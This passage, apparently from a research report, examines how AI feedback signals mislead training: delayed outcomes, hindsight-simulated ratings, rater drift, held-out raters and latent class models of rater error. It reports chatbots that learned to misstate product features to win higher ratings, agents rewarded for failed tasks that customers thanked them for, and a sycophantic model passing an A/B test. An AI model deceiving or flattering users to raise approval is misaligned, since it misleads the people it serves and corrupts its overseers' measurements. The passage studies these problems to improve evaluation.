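Fast training also limits which outcomes Cursor can train on. Jackson and colleagues want the data to come from the version being trained, or one very close to it, because older data make it easier to push a behavior past the point where it helps. If a bug takes two weeks to surface, Cursor may have released 67 newer versions by then. The bug would still help Cursor evaluate the old version, or check whether edits that survive the first hour tend to hold up. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer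 as Composer takes on longer tasks, since users will be judging finished work instead of single edits.

### Rating the advice after seeing the result

Programmers can at least run the code before they react to it. A shopper who rates a chatbot's advice at the end of the chat has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of asking for the rating later.

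They trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, the chatbot could see the features of three products, while the buyer had to ask about them. The buyer might need a television with 8K resolution, for example. Liang and colleagues scored each decision by its "true utility":

- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1.
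- Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A buyer who paid $1,000 when a suitable model cost $800 scored 0.8.

A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the buyers and supplied the ratings. When it gave its ratings at the end of each chat, the buyers' satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot told a buyer that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

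Training on early ratings rewards dishonesty, as a simple example shows. Suppose a television has a 10% chance of meeting the buyer's requirement, and the buyer gains 1 if it does and loses 1 if it doesn't. A dishonest chatbot makes her 95% sure that it does, so she expects 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and rates the chat highly. The purchase is actually worth 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80 on average. With an honest chatbot, she buys nothing, so she expects 0 and gets 0. The dishonest chatbot therefore gets a higher rating than the honest one unless ratings are based on the results of the purchase.

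Waiting for real purchases would be slow and would let people act on bad advice. Liang and colleagues instead had a language model simulate the result, and the simulated buyer rated the chat after seeing that result. They call this *hindsight simulation*. Even with limited information about the result, training with this method raised true utility above zero and also increased satisfaction.

They argue that the simulation doesn't need to be accurate, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the buyer. In the example above, if the simulation put the television's chances at 30% instead of 10%, the lie would score −0.40, still worse than honesty. But if it put them at 60%, the lie would score +0.20 and training would reward it. Keeping the simulation separate removes the chatbot's incentive to talk up the product, but errors in the simulation remain. A simulated outcome is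 a kind of nowcast, and someone has to check it against real outcomes.

Liang and colleagues also tested the shopping chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each person shopped for a product with an assigned requirement, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
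|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company with only the first ratings would have seen no real difference between the two chatbots and might have picked the worse one. The first ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback did not correlate significantly with true utility.

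This is good evidence that the timing of a rating can matter a great deal, but the setting was favorable. The study used only ten scenarios and prewritten chatbot replies. A single fact settled whether the product was suitable, and participants learned it immediately and for certain. For most advice, people don't get such a clear answer even years later.

People who decided not to buy learned nothing new before their second rating. If a chatbot wrongly talks a customer out of a suitable television, she has nothing to return and may never find out about the mistake. Her true utility is 0, the same as if no suitable television had existed. A shop that trained its chatbot on returns would miss this error too, and a chatbot that discouraged every doubtful purchase could score very well.

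### People who never find out

Users sometimes reveal how things turned out. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for "potentially disempowering" conversations, which could lead users to believe something false, adopt a value judgment that wasn't really theirs, or act against their own values. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations so that researchers didn't have to read them.

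About 0.076% of conversations, or 1 in 1,300, had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. Anthropic's summary of the research gives rates of 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

Sharma and colleagues examined how users felt about such conversations using a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs up. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms.

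Some conversations showed signs that the harm had actually happened. Where users had acted against their values or taken on a value judgment that wasn't theirs, ratings were well below average. Some users had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, and regretted it at once. In one summary of these conversations, users say, "You made me do stupid things." Where users had adopted false beliefs, however, ratings were still above average. Most of these users showed no regret and kept those beliefs.

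Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers identified the harm. They counted regret as a sign that a user had acted against their values, and someone who has just expressed it is likely to click thumbs down. They also counted remarks like "you've opened my eyes" as a sign that a user had adopted a false belief, and someone who says that is likely to click thumbs up. The ratings therefore can't show how often people who follow bad advice come to regret it.

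Timing may also partly explain the higher ratings for potentially disempowering conversations. The share of thumbs up rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and potentially disempowering conversations became more common over roughly the same period. Since more of them came from the later months, their ratings would be above the average for the whole period even if users rated them the same as other conversations from the same month. Comparing conversations within each month would remove this problem.

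The study is more useful as evidence of how few outcomes ever reach the company. In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations (about 720) had signs of an adopted false belief, and 0.018% (about 270) had signs of a regretted action. Sharma and colleagues think the true numbers are probably higher. Someone who regrets sending a message has little reason to go back to the chat and report it, and someone with a false belief doesn't know there is anything to report. An epidemiologist's delay correction accounts for late reports, so it would miss these people, who never report at all.

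In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when a model trains on the reactions of users who can't see the result. The study covers 127 simulated runs, some a year long, with two small Qwen3 models. In each run, the model worked on 30 tasks a day for simulated users and trained every night on the attempts a judge had accepted as successes.

Some of the runs were in a simulated online shop, where the users knew whether they had got the right product. When the shop's score for each purchase served as the judge, the model's exam results rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. Kongsilp then replaced that judge with a separate small model that was given only the request and the user's reaction. One version counted "thank you so much for trying to help me!" as praise, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night. A more cautious version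 ignored any reaction that wasn't a clear verdict. After two weeks, four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 of the runs that used the shop's score. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, and Kongsilp doesn't know why.

The other runs used a customer-service test called τ²-bench, in which success depends on changes to a database that the customer can't see. In the runs with the larger model, the cautious judge accepted 232 conversations as successes, but only 47 were. With the smaller model, only 42 of 212 were. About 80% of the lessons were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. For example, one customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights, and the agent didn't complete the task. The customer wrongly believed it had and replied, "C'est parfait. Merci pour votre aide. That is all I needed." The judge correctly understood that the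 customer was satisfied and accepted the conversation as a success.

The 80% figure partly reflects how weak the models were. Kongsilp reports that the judge accepted between 10% and 20% of the real successes, which implies that only about 9% to 17% of the larger model's roughly 2,700 conversations had succeeded. If the judge had picked conversations at random, the same share of the lessons would have been correct, compared with 20% when it relied on the customers' thanks. An agent that succeeded 90% of the time would get mostly correct lessons even if customers' thanks were unrelated to whether it had succeeded, but its customers would be just as bad at spotting the 10% of conversations that failed.

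Over 30 days, the larger model's exam score fell from 23% to 4% when it trained on customers' reactions. It fell to 13% when the model trained only on real successes, but with three runs of each kind, the difference could be chance. The difference was much clearer on airline tasks, where the model finished at 35% after training on real successes and 2% after training on customers' reactions.

### Which outcomes can serve as a reference

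Kongsilp concludes that a user's verdict is worth learning from only if the user could check the result. That rules out a user's thanks in τ²-bench and a thumbs-up from someone who has just come to believe a conspiracy theory, but allows a programmer's reaction to code that visibly fails to run.

An airline can also check its own database and see that the flights are still booked. τ²-bench does this automatically because its tasks have known correct results. At a real airline, an auditor or an AI judge would have to compare the records with what the customer asked for, but that is far easier than guessing from the customer's tone. Kongsilp suggests, but hasn't yet tested, using later actions such as returns, cancellations and repeated requests, because politeness may lead people to say thank you but not to keep a useless product.

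A company also has to know whether the answer caused the outcome. Programmers delete good code when a project changes direction, and shoppers return suitable televisions when they find a cheaper one. If the company assigns users at random to the old or the new version, these events should be about equally common in both groups, and any remaining difference in the averages is due to the version. Random assignment works well for comparing two versions, but it helps much less with training a reward model, which requires knowing whether each particular answer was good.

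| Outcome | Who can see the result? | Can the company link it to the answer? | What does it cover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer keeps or reverts an edit | The programmer, if the fault shows | Yes, inside its own editor | Coding |
| Buyer keeps or returns a product | The buyer | Partly, since people return things for other reasons | Purchases, but not advice against buying |
| Record changes in a database | The company | Yes | Tasks such as bookings and refunds |
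| User expresses regret in the chat | The user | Usually | People who come back and say so |
| User says thank you | Often nobody in the chat | Yes, but it isn't an outcome | Polite users |

Edits and database records can serve as a reference standard for the tasks they cover, as long as experts also audit a sample of the cases where nothing seemed to go wrong. Returns can do the same for purchases. Expressions of regret are too rare to estimate a rate from, but a sudden increase in them would be a useful warning.

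The remaining difficulty is that outcomes are harder to track in areas where potentially disempowering conversations are more common. About 40% of the conversations in Anthropic's December sample involved software development, where outcomes are easiest to track, although many of those conversations won't have produced an edit that anyone could follow. Fewer than 1% of software conversations were potentially disempowering, compared with about 5% for health and wellness and about 8% for relationships and lifestyle. In those two areas, the result may take months to appear, the company usually doesn't hear about it, and many other things affect whether a treatment or a marriage works out.

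ILINet covers the whole country every week, so a nowcast fitted to it doesn't have to guess about the places with the most flu. If an AI company calibrated its thumbs-up data against whether users kept the code its model wrote, that would be like fitting a national nowcast to data from one state with little flu. The company would have to assume that a thumbs-up means the same thing from a programmer whose code runs as from someone asking whether to leave their husband.

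## Held-out raters and repeated items as a check on drift

The meaning of a thumbs-up can change over time as well as between kinds of users. Suppose a company updates its chatbot, and its approval rate rises from 70% to 78% over the next month. The new model may give better answers, but the rise could also have other causes. News coverage may have made people more impressed with AI, an advertising campaign may have brought in users who are easier to please, or existing users may have become more lenient.

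Epidemiologists can settle the same uncertainty about a surge in searches by waiting for ILINet's figure. Google tried to settle it sooner with its spike detectors. Such a filter has some chance of working for flu, which spreads from person to person and can't double overnight, but a single update can improve all of a chatbot's answers at once. A filter that removed sudden rises in approval would remove the effect of every good update, and one that kept long-lasting rises would also keep those caused by lasting changes in the users.

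Approval figures alone can't separate these causes, so the company has to keep something fixed and see whether its approval changes too.

### Raters the policy never learned from

A *held-out rater pool* is a group of raters whose labels the company never uses in training. If the training raters happen to like exclamation marks, the policy learns to use them and those raters' approval goes up. If approval rises from 70% to 78% among the training raters but only from 70% to 72% among the held-out raters, most of the improvement comes from catering to the training raters' particular tastes.

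*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an early version of this test, which OpenAI ran on InstructGPT. About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test produced the training data. OpenAI then hired other people from the same vendors without screening them, and these new raters also strongly preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3.

In a second experiment, OpenAI divided its labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on four of them and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this for each group. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the held-out group. The drop is small, and 69.6% is not far below the 72.6% rate at which training labelers agreed with each other.

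The result suggests that the reward models hadn't merely learned a few people's tastes. But OpenAI had selected and guided the labelers to judge as its own researchers would, so they had a lot in common. The experiment also didn't test whether the labelers' standards changed over time.

Reward models predict preferences less accurately when people are less alike. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from the international PRISM dataset to test this in seven countries. A general-purpose reward model predicted people's preferences with an average accuracy of 58.6%. Its accuracy ranged from 51.6% in Mexico, barely better than chance, to 64.1% in South Africa. Further training on ratings from each country raised the average to 62.1% when tested on other people from the same country. Accuracy rose to 60.9% in Mexico but fell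 to 61.8% in South Africa. Some of the average gain may come from training on PRISM's type of conversation, which is often about controversial topics, rather than from learning national preferences.

Model rankings also vary with raters' age. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among British participants under 35 and tenth among those 55 and over. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, so some of this movement is noise, but noise alone probably doesn't explain why rankings varied so much more with age than with politics or ethnicity.

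Participants chose their own topics, so the age groups may partly have been judging different conversations. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* by drawing all raters' items from one set of answers to gender-related prompts. They report that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. This percentage comes from a regression on a five-point scale, so it probably describes the odds of a higher toxicity rating rather than the rating itself.

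A new mix of users can therefore raise approval without anyone changing their mind. If younger users approve 80% of answers and older users 60%, a service with equal numbers of each has 70% approval. If nine in ten users are younger, approval is 78%. The company can remove this effect by keeping each age group's weight fixed from month to month, much as CDC weights states by population. This works only for characteristics the company knows, and people don't usually tell a chatbot their age before rating an answer.

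A held-out pool of paid raters avoids the problem because its membership stays the same, but it has to be large enough. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, prove a bound on how far a reward model's error on its own raters can be from its error on the whole population. With a fixed number of raters, the bound stays above zero however many labels each of them gives. The average approval rate of a pool behaves in a similar way:

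$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{1}{m}\left(\text{variance between raters} + \frac{\text{variance within a rater}}{n}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of raters and $n$ is the number of labels from each. More labels per rater shrink only the second term. If raters' personal approval rates typically differ from the average by 10 points, an estimate from 40 raters has a 95% margin of error of about ±3 points, even with unlimited labels. For a fixed total number of labels, the estimate is most precise when each label comes from a different rater.

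That advice is for measuring the level of approval. Keeping the same raters helps when measuring a change in approval, because any constant strictness affects both months equally and cancels out. However, the raters' standards can still change between months.

### The same answers, rated again

To check whether raters' standards have drifted, a company can mix answers they judged months ago in with new ones. The old answers haven't changed, so if the approval rate for them rises from 70% to 75%, the raters have become more lenient.

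Ghafouri and colleagues point out that most datasets of human feedback lack such repeats, and suggest that even a small set would be informative. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, shows the value and limits of a small set. Two annotators each labeled 80 hidden repeats. One gave 61 of them the same label as before, and the other gave 67 the same label. The second annotator also marked 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers as "annoying" in one batch and 10.0% in another, labeled on a different day. The repeats couldn't confirm a change of that size, because only two of that annotator's labels on the repeats switched to "annoying" and none switched back.

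About a fifth of the repeated labels changed in that study. If raters of AI answers changed their minds as often, a company would need about 630 repeats to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point rise in approval. Comparing different answers of the same kind would take more ratings, about 1,250 in each period, because some answers are easier to approve than others. Repeating the same answers removes that variation.

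The company should look at the average change in repeated ratings as well as how much individual ratings move. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators saw some pairs of answers again after a long delay and in reverse order. No rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale, which is good evidence that the annotators weren't answering at random. It is weaker evidence against drift, because every rating could have risen by one point and still produced that result.

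Repeated items have practical problems too. Raters may remember an answer, and an old model's answer may come to look dated, so its ratings could fall even if raters are as lenient as ever with new answers. Repeats also work better for paid raters than for users, who would find it strange if a chatbot showed them last year's conversation and asked them to rate it again.

### An unchanged model, shown at the same time

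For users' clicks, the company can keep the old model running and show it to a random share of users. Random assignment makes the two groups similar in age, mood and the questions they ask. Suppose the approval rates are:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Users given the new model | 70% (still on the old model) | 78% |
| Users who keep the old model | 70% | 75% |

Approval of the old model rose by five points although the model was the same. Those five points belong to the raters, in a broad sense that includes who they are and what they ask. The update accounts for the other three:

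$$(78 - 70) - (75 - 70) = 3$$

The company needs about 3,100 ratings of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. If users rate one answer in a hundred, the company has to give them about 310,000 answers from a model it believes is worse.

Chatbot Arena has unintentionally run something close to this experiment. Its voters can pick a winner, declare a tie or say that both answers are bad. Because many of the models were fixed versions, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) could track 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024.

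For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged about 17% over the period. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare directly, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Chen and colleagues checked whether the rise came from people asking harder questions. It was still 1.57 points a month after they adjusted for language, subject, difficulty and length, and 1.30 points among easy, single-question prompts in English. Changes to the website didn't explain the rise either. The log doesn't contain the prompts, so the adjustment may have missed some change in what people asked.

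The rise also appeared among voters who stayed on the site for at least a month, at 1.90 points a month. The log identifies voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people. Replacing the voters who stayed with newcomers wouldn't have helped, because people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each later month of arrival. Neither group would therefore give a held-out pool a fixed standard.

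Drift this large can hide real progress. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across all models went from 19.4% at the start to 20.6% at the end. Anyone who tracked only that share would have concluded that the models hadn't improved.

Unchanged models can be used to correct for this. For each of 18 frequently judged models, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly shift using only pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted the shift from the model's own results. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 seemed to be getting significantly worse, although none had changed. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. As with a flu nowcast, the correction uses data from outside the series being corrected, but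 here those data are more votes by the same public.

Choices between two answers were steadier than judgments of whether the answers were acceptable. Among votes that picked a winner in 2024, the share going to the stronger model showed no trend. That share fell by several points in 2023, but there were far fewer votes that year. So comparisons may need less correction for drift than thumbs-up clicks, because people who have become harder to please can still tell which of two answers they prefer.

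The three checks respond differently to the possible causes of a rise in approval:

| Why approval rose | Held-out raters judge the new model | Paid raters judge old answers again | Random users get the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers improved | Approval rises | No change | No change |
| The policy learned the training raters' quirks | Little or no change | No change | No change |
| Different users arrived | No change | No change | Approval rises |
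| Everyone became more lenient, perhaps because of news coverage | Approval rises | Approval rises | Approval rises |

The company could use the last two checks together to find out whether its raters or its users had changed. If users start approving of the old model more often while paid raters judge the old answers as before, the cause is probably a new mix of users or questions.

The subtraction assumes that a change in the raters affects both models equally. If users have come to like emojis and only the new model uses them, the three points credited to the update include the effect of that change in taste. The company may be happy with that, because those are its current users. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting both a corrected figure and a current one, because a higher standard may reflect a real change in what people need. The corrected figure is better for comparing this year's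 model with last year's, and the current one is better for judging whether users are satisfied.

A company can't run every old model forever, but keeping at least one in use throughout gives later versions a common point of comparison. Adding up the gains from each version to the next can mislead when the mix of questions changes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows this problem with chains of comparisons in a simulation with four models and two kinds of task. One model had a 90% chance of beating another on the first task and a 20% chance on the second, and the questions gradually shifted from the first task to the second. Retiring the second of those two models halfway through changed the final ranking of all four, because its old results no longer described how it would do on the new questions.

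### Biases that all the raters share

Comparison with an unchanged model can show how much of a rise comes from the update, but it can't reveal a bias that all the raters share. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o, for example, was favorable. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, the "stronger" model is the one voters usually prefer, so a constant bias toward long answers would look like a stable ranking.

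Held-out raters don't help if they have the same weakness as the training raters. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether an AI judge can replace human annotators, and it lists bias shared by the judge and the humans as a limitation of every test that relies on human annotations.

The work itself may bias raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters who spend long periods under stress, or reading about violence and self-harm, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They propose a plan for auditing this hypothesis but don't report a measured effect. The evidence that such work causes psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare AI answers.

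A large workforce wouldn't remove the bias. Suppose 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain makes a rater 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. The overall preference for that answer rises by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points, whether the company has a hundred raters or a million. This increase is as large as the update's whole effect in the earlier example.

Shared conditions can also make an average less precise than it looks. Raters who work for the same vendor, on the same schedule and under the same instructions may be lenient or strict together. If $n$ raters give one label each and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two raters' labels, the *effective sample size* is the number of independent raters who would provide the same information:

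$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

With 1,000 raters and a correlation of 0.05, the effective number of raters is 1,000 / 50.95, or about 20. For an approval rate of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about ±20 points, compared with ±3 for 1,000 independent raters. Hiring a million raters from the same group would still leave the effective number at about 20. Spreading the original 1,000 across five vendors would raise it to about 91 if raters at different vendors are independent of one another.

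Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that nobody has directly measured this correlation among raters who produce training data, so 0.05 is only an illustration. Chatbot Arena provides some indirect evidence that people's verdicts move together. When Chen and colleagues allowed for events that affect all of a week's votes, the standard error of their trend rose from 0.07 to 0.18 points a month. Ignoring those events would have been equivalent to claiming more than six times as much data as they had. An unchanged model helps because a mood that affects all the raters equally cancels out when they judge both models in the same week.

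The proposed audit checks the labels for signs of strain, such as preferences that shift during a session or after a run of disturbing prompts, or that shift among many raters at once when a vendor changes its rules. If preferences stay stable after auditors account for topic, model version and instructions, the hypothesis becomes less likely. A company could improve the test by giving raters the same few comparisons at the beginning and end of each session.

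If the raters were under strain from their first day, though, their repeated labels might be consistent. To detect the effect of strain, the company would need to assign raters at random to two working conditions and have both groups judge the same answers. Even that would miss mistakes people make under any conditions. For example, raters in both groups might believe a confident answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine, and someone would have to look up the dose to find the mistake.

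## Estimating rater error when no label can be trusted

Many judgments are harder to check than a dose, which someone can look up. Doctors have long had this problem with diagnoses. Walter and Irwig cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test used no well-defined gold standard, or reference standard.

Statisticians can estimate how often diagnostic tests are wrong without a trusted label. They use a *latent class model*, which assumes that each patient either has the disease or doesn't, and infer the error rates from how often the tests agree. If this worked for AI feedback, a company could estimate its raters' sensitivity and specificity, and therefore the true share of good answers, without paying experts.

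### Two rater groups and two sets of prompts

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two imperfect tests can be enough if everyone in two populations with different rates of disease takes both. For AI, the tests become two groups of raters, A and B, and the populations become two sets of prompts, one easy for the policy and one hard. Suppose both groups judge every answer, with these results:

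| | Both approve | Only A approves | Only B approves | Neither approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 58.8% | 19.2% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Hard prompts | 32.4% | 21.6% | 11.6% | 34.4% |

Each row adds up to 100%, so any three of its numbers determine the fourth, and the table contains six independent numbers. There are also six unknowns: the share of good answers in each set, and each group's sensitivity and specificity. Solving for them requires three assumptions:

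- The two sets have different shares of good answers.
- Each group has the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets.
- Among answers of the same true quality, the groups make their mistakes independently.

If $\theta$ is the share of good answers in a set, the third assumption gives

$$P(\text{both approve}) = \text{sens}_A\,\text{sens}_B\,\theta + (1-\text{spec}_A)(1-\text{spec}_B)(1-\theta)$$

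The other three columns have similar formulas. The solution takes four steps:

1. Compare approval rates. Group A approves 78% of answers to easy prompts and 54% of answers to hard ones, a gap of 24 points. Group B approves 68% and 44%, which is also a gap of 24 points. Each group's gap equals its Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) times $\theta_1 - \theta_2$, the difference between the true shares.
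2. Find how much the groups agree beyond chance. If their verdicts on easy prompts were unrelated, both would approve 0.78 × 0.68 = 53.04% of the answers. The actual figure is 58.8%, an excess of 5.76 points. On hard prompts the excess is 8.64 points. Under the third assumption, the excess comes only from both groups responding to true quality, and it equals $J_A J_B\,\theta(1-\theta)$.
3. Divide each excess by the product of the two gaps, 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.0576. The Js cancel, leaving $\theta_1(1-\theta_1)/(\theta_1-\theta_2)^2 = 1$ and $\theta_2(1-\theta_2)/(\theta_1-\theta_2)^2 = 1.5$. These hold if 80% of the easy answers and 40% of the hard ones are good.
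4. Work out the error rates. Each group's J is 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6. Putting this into the approval-rate formula behind the Rogan–Gladen correction gives group A a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and group B 0.8 for both.

A mirror-image solution fits the data equally well. In it, 20% and 60% of the answers are good, and both groups approve bad answers more often than good ones. The company has to rule this solution out by assuming that its raters do better than chance.

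Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a study in a school district and 1,322 from a study at a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. The sanatorium study had also given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed, and there the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. This agreement supports the estimates of missed cases, but it doesn't check the estimates of false alarms. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume that errors are independent when tests work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but that assumption is less obviously reasonable for two skin tests.

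The second assumption may not hold for AI. Prompts that are hard for the policy are probably hard for raters too, so specificity may well be lower on the hard set. Using a strong and a weak model on the same prompts wouldn't necessarily help, because in Fiedler's biology test the same judge told right answers from wrong ones much better for one model than for the other.

### Many raters

With three raters, one set of prompts is enough, because the verdicts can combine in eight ways, giving seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had already published a method for any number of observers, with errors in patients' records in mind. The data-labeling company Toloka includes it in its software. The method usually starts from the majority verdict on each answer, then alternates between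 two steps:

1. Estimate each rater's error rates, treating the current verdicts as provisional truth.
2. Recalculate the probability that each answer is good, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate.

It stops when the numbers settle. Suppose two raters with a sensitivity and specificity of 60% approve an answer, and one with 95% for both rejects it. If half of all answers are good, the probability that this one is good is

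$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.05}{0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.95} \approx 11\%$$

The method therefore overrules the majority. This is sensible if the 95% is right, but that figure also comes from the pattern of agreement.

### Bad answers that everyone approves

Suppose the policy writes three kinds of answers, and both rater groups react to them in the same way:

| Kind of answer | Share | Group A | Group B |
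|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | Approves | Approves |
| Bad but polished | 20% | Approves | Approves |
| Plainly bad | 30% | Rejects | Rejects |

If 50 of 100 answers are good, and two groups of raters both approve all 50 good answers and the same 20 bad ones, each group's specificity is 60%. But because the groups never disagree, a latent class model will estimate that 70% of the answers are good and that both groups have perfect sensitivity and specificity, which fits the data exactly.

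Collecting a million more labels would only narrow the interval around 70%. A second set of prompts with a different mix wouldn't help either, since the groups would still agree on everything. The model has correctly found two classes of answers, but it has separated them by polish rather than quality, and no one could tell this from the verdicts.

The model can score more accurate raters below less accurate ones. Suppose a third group approves every good answer and rejects half of the polished bad ones. Its true specificity is 80%, the highest of the three. The model will still rate groups A and B as perfect, and it will count the third group's correct rejections of polished answers as mistakes, giving that group a sensitivity of 60/70, or 86%.

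Medical statisticians have measured this effect in less extreme cases. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated 504,000 data sets with four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. A model that assumed independence overestimated the sensitivity of those two tests by a median of 9 percentage points, and sometimes by as much as 40. It tended to underestimate the specificity of the other two.

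The usual checks didn't expose the problem reliably. They compare the observed agreement between each pair of tests with the agreement the fitted model predicts. They flagged the pair that shared errors only 10% to 12% of the time, and wrongly flagged the other two tests 50% to 65% of the time. The two-test method of Hui and Walter offers even less of a check, because its model estimates six unknowns from six numbers and so usually fits them exactly.

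Statisticians can add terms for shared errors, and *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes several ways to do so. But Okkaoglu and colleagues note that allowing every pair of tests to share errors usually creates more unknowns than the data can determine, so someone has to know in advance which tests are likely to fail together.

In another simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, the simple model did much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth, even when its assumption of independence was wrong. In the polished-answer example, though, the two approaches are equally bad, because a company that treated group A's labels as the truth would also conclude that 70% of the answers were good.

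### How often AI judges are wrong together

AI judges are the cheapest way to get many verdicts on the same answer, so they are the natural raters for these models, but they make many of the same mistakes as one another.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral toward another. The reference was the majority label from the hundred people who had labeled each item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the effective sample size formula, nine such models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the items they agreed on.

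Kohli estimates that people did better, with ten human labels worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones across three datasets. But the estimate treats the majority view of those same people as the right answer, so a mistake that most of them made counts as correct. Human raters could share far more errors than this comparison suggests.

More accurate judges may be less independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Ten judges built from five small open models were much less accurate, but the average correlation between their errors was only 0.21.

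*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found higher correlations among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. But choosing judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem. In each of the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel, the two judges came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found much lower correlations between leading models and small open ones, averaging 0.07, so a company that wants to use a latent class model should probably pair judges of very different ability.

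Using a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Some of this difference may reflect disagreement among the human raters. But if a company put two such judges and a group of human raters into a latent class model, the company could easily conclude that the humans were the inaccurate ones.

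### Latent class models applied to AI judges

An early test had mixed results. *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a version of Dawid and Skene's method to estimate a model's *win rate*, the share of prompts on which people prefer its answer to another model's. The table gives the method's average error, in percentage points, when it used no human labels.

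| Dataset | Judges' raw win rate | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| HANNA (stories) | 7.9 | 12.9 |
| OpenMEVA-MANS (stories) | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| LLMBar (instructions) | 14.2 | 14.0 |
| LLMEval² (instructions) | 17.8 | 15.7 |
| MT-Bench (instructions) | 16.2 | 19.0 |

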